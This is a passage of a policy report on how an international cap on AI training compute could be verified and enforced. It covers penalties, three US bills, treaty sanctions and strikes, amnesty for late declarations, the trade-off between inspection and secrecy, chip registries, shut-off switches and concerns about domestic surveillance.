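- The 2026 indictment that describes replica servers at Super Micro's customer concerns sales of about $2.5 billion. It remains an allegation unless a court convicts the defendants.

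A company is more likely to pay a penalty than its executives are to go to prison. Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Its annual revenue was more than $4 billion.

Suppliers often say they didn't know where their products were going. At hearings in early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about chips that reportedly reached China through Megaspeed, the large importer in Southeast Asia. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. Under a cap, a duty to keep and check delivery records would be easier to enforce than a rule that depends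 on proving what an executive knew.

The Texas guilty pleas came about five months after the last shipment. That is quick for a criminal case, but several forbidden training runs could have finished in that time. Stopping a violation in progress therefore requires the power to switch chips off, although prosecution can deter later violations.

### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, American law gives no agency a general power to enforce a compute cap. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the voluntary White House accord has no stated consequences for companies that ignore it. Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

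| Proposal | Who examines models | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Mandatory standards, civil penalties, emergency orders to halt |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |

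The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a cap needs. Hashim and colleagues report that it would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Those inputs include computing power, so the centre could presumably impose a cap this way. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because an operator may never release a forbidden model. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

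Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, promised civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement didn't give the penalty amounts, so we can't calculate how strongly they would deter a company. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, though a run of 10²⁴ FLOP might not justify using it. Most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

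The MONITOR Act would apply its main control when a model is released. This would give companies that want to sell their models a strong reason to cooperate, but it would be less useful against a company that trains a forbidden model for its own research.

Legislators have already strengthened the FRONTIER Act. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) complained that an earlier version let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. That version would also have overridden state laws immediately, even though the federal system of private assurance would take years to set up. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined catastrophic risk by the same thresholds as California's SB 53. A breach of a low compute cap would not necessarily reach those thresholds.

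### When the violator is a government

Penal laws are of little use when a government ordered the violation itself, because it is unlikely to prosecute its own officials. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it accepted a duty to punish the use of chemical weapons. The convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used them in March 2017, which the government denied. In April 2021 the other members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation that implements the convention.

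Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council could respond to a violation by requiring closer monitoring, making the violator give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But the council would at first include only the United States and China, so neither could be outvoted. If one committed a violation, the other would probably have to act alone or with allies.

Sanctions can come years after a violation is exposed. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. In those 52 months, the 1,000 chips in the running example could complete more than 50 forbidden runs.

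If such measures fail, or if there is no time for them, the draft allows "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may use them only as a last resort, and only with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

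Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Each would find it hard to believe the other's promise not to retaliate, particularly if the evidence left a 23% chance that the target was innocent. A diversion of 1,000 chips would hardly justify the risk of retaliation.

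AI 2040 relies on a similar threat, in which each side can destroy the other's computing power and expects to lose its own in return. *Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar gives a fairly clear signal that missiles are coming. The equivalent warning for AI would be a panel of experts agreeing, after much argument, that something dangerous might be happening. The essay adds that a government could carry out the threat for unrelated reasons, for example if its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's.

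For small violations, the other parties need penalties they can adjust and reverse. Baker and colleagues mention export controls, sanctions, the withdrawal of shared benefits and matching the violation. Matching is simple, but if the United States answered a forbidden Chinese run with one of its own, it would produce a second model of the kind the cap was meant to prevent. Withholding chips avoids that problem. Suppose the agreement cut a violator's future deliveries by five chips for every chip diverted. If the gain and the loss are both measured in chips, a detection probability above 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, is enough to deter diversion. This penalty works only against a country that depends on others for its chips, and it becomes less effective as that country's own factories improve.

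### Confession and late declarations

Suppose the operator's management discovers that a team has secretly used the 1,000 chips for forbidden training. If management says nothing, the operator has a 20% chance of paying the $400 million penalty, an expected cost of $80 million. The operator has a financial reason to confess only if confessing costs less than that, so it has none if the penalty is $400 million whether it confesses or is caught.

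Severe penalties don't necessarily discourage confession. Raising the penalty for concealment to $1 billion would make confessing worthwhile for any penalty below $200 million, if the chance of discovery stayed at 20 percent. But people who face ruin may work harder to destroy evidence, which would make discovery less likely. The discount for confessing matters more than the severity of the penalty, and it has to reach the people who decide whether to confess, because a manager who expects to go to prison won't confess to save the company money.

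Chips that an operator declares late deserve a separate rule, because some omissions will be honest mistakes. Albania, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994, found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in an old bunker years later and declared it in 2003. Inspectors oversaw the agent's destruction, and in 2007 Albania became the first country to finish eliminating its declared stock.

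An agreement on computing power could offer an amnesty of perhaps 60 days, starting after the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for the opening register. An operator that came forward would keep its chips if they were registered and fit under the cap. The offer should end for any site once the verifier begins to investigate it, or operators would wait until they were investigated to come forward. The amnesty should cover possession but not use, since 1,000 hidden chips could complete two forbidden runs in 60 days. The operator would also have to hand over records of how the chips had been used.

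Smuggled chips would be the hardest to include in the registry. A Chinese company that declared them would be admitting to a breach of American law and might expose its suppliers to long prison sentences. The United States would probably have to promise not to use the declarations in court. Congress would then have to accept that some smugglers would go free, though many of its members want more prosecutions.

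## What each measure costs in secrecy and cooperation

A verifier with enough access to a data centre to detect cheating can usually see other things too. An inspector looking for the 1,000 missing chips in the running example may also learn how the operator connects its machines, or that the army rents part of the building. If a rival government can read the inspector's report, even an operator that complies with the cap has a reason to refuse the visit.

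### When no level of inspection is acceptable

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the risk of monitoring exposing other military information blocks more agreements than mistrust does. A state can always prove that it is complying by letting the other side look. The paper's model implies that if looking revealed nothing else of military use, two rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would notice cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so neither side would lose anything by agreeing, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

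In the model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. (Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both can arm.) A deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to expose cheating that cheating doesn't pay, which sets a minimum level of openness. What the monitoring state learns must also not be so useful that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. An acceptable level of inspection exists only if

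minimum openness that deters cheating ≤ maximum openness that is safe

If the minimum is above the maximum, and satellites and spies can't reveal enough on their own, no deal is possible.

Suppose each round of inspections has a 50% chance of exposing a violation and a 10% chance of exposing a military secret. The government in the earlier example had to face a 91% chance of punishment to be deterred, so the verifier needs four rounds, even if exposure always leads to punishment. Four rounds have a 34% chance of exposing a secret. If the rival would choose to exploit what it learns once that chance passes 25%, the host can safely allow only two rounds, so no number of rounds satisfies both sides. But if better-designed inspections cut the chance of exposing a secret to 5% a round, four rounds would carry a 19% risk and a deal would be possible.

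Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in history. In the 1920s the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft. A factory could switch from civilian to military planes, so such limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The INF Treaty became possible after both sides settled for narrower inspections.

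The theory explains these cases well, but secrecy is not the only obstacle to an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that each side also holds out for the best terms it can get. The United States and China could therefore fail to agree on a cap even if both knew how to verify it.

### How severe the trade-off is for AI

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. AI chips are small, and the same chips serve civilian and military purposes. But most of them are in commercial buildings, where inspectors would see fewer military secrets than on a base.

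The amount of openness needed also depends on how low the cap is. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less. By the same logic, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP needs more openness than one of 10²⁷, because a small hidden project can overtake everyone else only if they have stopped.

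Harack and colleagues apply the trade-off to AI and say its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a measure reveals beyond compliance, and how much the other side's spies already know. A measure that revealed only whether the operator had stayed within the cap would involve no trade-off.

They would try to approximate this with a data centre that the parties build and guard together. Each operator would commit to its records by publishing hashes, then send the records to the shared centre, which would run the checks and release only the results. Amodo, which has an interest because it builds verification hardware, calls the general approach "structured transparency". The parties agree on a short list of claims to check, and the operator keeps everything else private, including model weights and customer data.

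Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival may infiltrate a neutral monitor, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. A shared data centre that handled the secrets of both countries' AI companies would be a prime target for spies.

### The measures compared

The ratings of intrusiveness in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that any technical protections work.

| Measure | What the verifier learns | What else may leak | Intrusiveness | Main cost | Works without consent? |
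|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | That the chips aren't running | Almost nothing | Very low | All the work the chips would have done | Partly: a large site that is running gives off visible heat |
| Satellite images, trade records | That a large site probably exists | Nearby buildings, including military ones | Low | Images and analysts | Yes |
| Site power meter | Roughly how many chips are busy | How much business the operator has | Low | One meter per site | No |
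| Zero-knowledge proofs | That an approved model wrote a reply | Very little | Low | 72 to 94 times the computing for each reply proved | No |
| Chip registry | Who holds how many chips, and where | Expansion plans, military sites | Low for companies, high for armies | Paperwork | No |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Military sites | Low for companies, high for armies | Software and landmark servers | No |
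| Sensors on supply cables | Whether a chip departs from its declared work | Clues to training methods | Medium | Sensors and reference recordings | No |
| Signed telemetry | How hard chips work, and which work together | Size and timing of projects, more if there is a backdoor | Medium | New firmware or new chips | No |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether sampled work matches the record | Weights and user data, if the sealed computer fails | Medium | Taps, storage, trusted computers | No |
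| Inspections | Which chips and cables are really there | Layout, security arrangements, military equipment | High | Inspectors and interruptions | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What the work is for, where hidden sites are | Algorithms and anything else staff know | High | Protection and rewards | Whistleblowers only |
| Sharing all research | What each experiment does | Algorithms, by design | Very high | Trade secrets and any technical lead | No |

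Before an agreement exists, a government can check on a rival only with measures that don't need the rival's consent. Satellite images and trade records reveal almost nothing about what chips compute. A whistleblower could reveal a great deal, but may never come forward. Under an agreement, verifying a limit on the number of chips held would mostly expose where they are. Verifying a limit on training runs means examining what the chips compute, which puts algorithms, weights and user data at risk. A limit on computing time for each purpose is the most intrusive to verify, because someone has to understand what the research is for.

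The last row comes from Plan A, the agreement in the AI 2040 scenario. Everyone could see anything that an AI researcher could see, except model weights and customer data. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works for the AI evaluation group METR, supports the idea because outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance which questions to ask. But this openness would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. The author expects a more limited system of outside audits instead.

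### Why a shutdown reveals least and costs most

To confirm that a hall is off, the verifier needs a power reading near zero and some assurance that no other cable feeds the chips. It doesn't need to know what the chips were doing, for whom, or with which model. Of the measures in the table, this one reveals the least to a rival about the operator's work.

The operator has to give up computing power for this privacy. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour, switching off the site in the running example would cost about $1.75 billion a year. Setting aside 100 chips for zero-knowledge proofs would cost about $1.75 million a year, but the proofs would not show what the other chips were doing.

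Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban without inspectors, because they would not have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. But the ban would have meant an economy without motor vehicles, which no government would have accepted.

A shutdown makes more sense as an alternative to opening a site to inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires chips that nobody can verify to be switched off, so an operator with a very sensitive data hall could keep its secrets by shutting the hall down. That would be a fair choice for a company with one such hall, but much harsher for a country whose chips lacked the features needed for verification.

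### When one side holds most of the chips

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China. Those shares of a world total of 44 million H100-equivalents would be about 32 million for the United States and 4.4 million for China. Treating the two countries alike can therefore mean several things.

Inspectors would have to check about 95,000 chips in the United States and 13,000 in China to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing from either country. If each country instead accepted 13,000 checks, the chance of detection would be 95% in China and about 34% in the United States. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to insist on equal chances of detection, which would require the United States to accept about seven times as many checks as China.

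The limit itself can also affect the parties unequally. An equal limit on chips held would require the United States to give up far more chips, while a freeze at present levels would lock in its lead. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run would be the same for everyone, but the party with more chips could still do seven times as many permitted runs.

The two countries also have different secrets to protect. Outsiders already know a good deal about American data centres from permits and company announcements, but much less about Chinese ones. The United States would therefore learn more from a registry or an inspection than China would. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured inspections during the Cold War for a similar reason, while the more closed Soviet Union resisted them. But American companies have the stronger models, so they have more to lose if a rival sees their training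 algorithms. The two governments might be able to trade openness about data centres for openness about algorithms.

### Chinese views of verification

Chinese officials have said little in public about verifying a cap. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI. Xinhua's account of his remarks, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), doesn't mention verification. A month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a worldwide slowdown that included China. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability".

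Some Chinese scholars are more open to the idea. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, rejects the usual advice to build trust first and cooperate afterwards. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that Cold War arms control began without trust, and wants the United States and China to develop verification tools without waiting for it. Dong says these tools should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and could use cryptography to keep model weights and data hidden. Dong is mainly concerned with safety tests of models, so this supports verification in general rather than a cap.

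Dong also argues that American safety standards double as industrial policy, because American institutions write them for American products and use them to decide who gets access. This suspicion is common in China. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

Chip monitoring draws particular objections. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a leaked American draft rule on chip exports, which the government withdrew in March. Foreign buyers of more than 1,000 advanced chips would have had to disclose what their data centre was for, who rented it and how their models were designed. American officials might also have inspected the servers and read the logs. The paper calls this "one-way transparency" and a challenge to the host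 country's judicial sovereignty and data security. A treaty that opened American sites to Chinese inspectors would make the transparency mutual, but it would not resolve the concerns about sovereignty and data security.

Americans are also suspicious of China. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics believe Beijing has a long history of deception over arms control and will use talks as cover for attacking export controls.

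Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) sets out three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and describes them as complementary. It says that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments.

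### Military and intelligence sites

Armed forces have a reason to hide even the number and location of their chips. Harack and colleagues point out that a military which considers its chips crucial won't want a rival to know where they all are, because the rival could use that information to plan an attack. They suggest researching a method in which inspectors would check chips in a sealed container, which the military would then move to a secret location. Monitoring equipment would report on the chips' work without revealing where they were. Nobody has yet shown that this would work. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about AI inside weapons, where they expect detailed rules to remain very hard to verify even after five years of effort.

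Exempting military sites is simpler, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission on the grounds that inspecting the bases could have given the United States a list of targets, and Iran might have refused any deal that required such inspections. The gap was tolerable because a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which Iran could make only in large plants that inspectors were watching.

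A military hall full of AI chips is more like the centrifuge plant than the test site, because it contains everything needed for a violation except data and code. If the agreement exempted 1% of each party's chips, the United States could hide 320,000 H100-equivalents and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. China could hide 44,000 and would need 16 hours. With the same exemptions, reaching a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the United States about three months and China about 22 months. A low cap would therefore work only with a tiny exemption. If each country could exempt only 100 chips, it would need 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but no large military would be satisfied with so few.

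### Backdoors and remote shut-off

Both governments would also worry that verification equipment could be used to spy on them. Harack and colleagues say the whole structure of a finished advanced chip can't feasibly be checked without destroying it. A state therefore can't rule out that the maker of a chip that reports its workload is also using it to spy. Separate devices, such as network taps, are easier to accept because they can use older, simpler chips that both sides inspect or manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work. That seems optimistic, because the simulated tap described earlier fell far short of a real data centre's speed.

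A shut-off switch carries a more obvious danger, because under Plan A either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in any data centre at any time. One government could stop the other's AI services during a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and a hacker who stole its keys could do the same. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring shared approval, which would guard against this, but with only two parties it would also let a cheating government veto a shutdown.

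A compromise might let either side order a short pause but require both to agree to extend it. At $2 per chip-hour, even a five-day pause of all chips would cost about $7.6 billion in the United States and $1.1 billion in China. The power to pause would therefore have to be limited to a particular site or group of chips, as in the step-by-step response that Baker and colleagues recommend.

### False accusations

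In their main model, Coe and Vaynman assume that an honest state never triggers an alarm. They acknowledge that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. The monitor in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5% of honest sites each month, which would give an honest site a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second, independent alarm would reduce that chance to 3%.

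False alarms expose secrets as well as costing money, because the verifier responds to each one by looking more closely. A party that wanted to spy could exploit this by raising suspicions about the sites that interested it most. The verifier can limit the exposure by starting with less revealing checks and reading code only if those fail to settle the question.

One side may treat the other's secrecy as evidence of guilt, as happened with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that had concealed the programmes. That agency also protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of banned weapons.

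Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear inspection. Without such a rule, a party could hide cheating by refusing to be checked. The case of Iraq suggests limiting the presumption to checks that the parties agreed on in advance, with protections they considered sufficient. A party that refuses broader checks may only be protecting unrelated secrets.

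### Surveillance and power at home

Some objections come from citizens rather than rival governments. A state that knows where every AI chip is, what it computes and how to stop it could use that knowledge and control against critics, competitors or an opposition party. When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several people called the plan's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon".

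The blogger Scott Alexander replied to them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and admit inspectors. Alexander compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies must also register and be inspected. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but haven't created a police state. Chip rules should be easier to enforce, because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the country.

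Laptops and phones would stay outside the system. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could gather that many in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to limit it or have the chips redesigned so they couldn't train AI.

Alexander also argues that critics of Plan A overlook existing surveillance. American banks report suspicious payments, and OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. In January 2026 the US government introduced rules that make chipmakers vet their customers, and Alexander knows of no critic who objected. This is a good argument against a double standard, but existing surveillance is a poor reason to accept more.

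The comparison with medicines works best for the registry, which would list companies rather than patients. It is weaker for the more intrusive measures, because drug controls don't let a foreign government switch off a factory, and network taps would handle ordinary users' conversations even if the verifier received only hashes. The comparison also depends on a high cap. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 of chips at the running example's price. Such a rule would cover university laboratories and small firms as well as large data centres.

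Alexander accepts that Plan A would restrict freedom, including by banning the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To keep power from concentrating, the plan would make companies publish their research methods, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish. But Alexander thinks that without an agreement, one company, or the government that controls it, would probably end up far ahead of everyone else. Critics who fear concentrated power would have to compare the plan with that outcome.

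Baker and colleagues agree that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. To limit these risks, they propose shared approval of enforcement, technology that keeps the checked data confidential, and strict vetting of taps and sensors. They would also monitor only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips in use for several months. This would exclude nearly all individuals and small companies.

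It would also leave out the diversion in the running example, which takes 1,000 chips and 29 days. To enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a government has to give up this safeguard and monitor much smaller groups of chips. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the government could keep the safeguard, because even 10,000 chips would need about eight years to break the cap.
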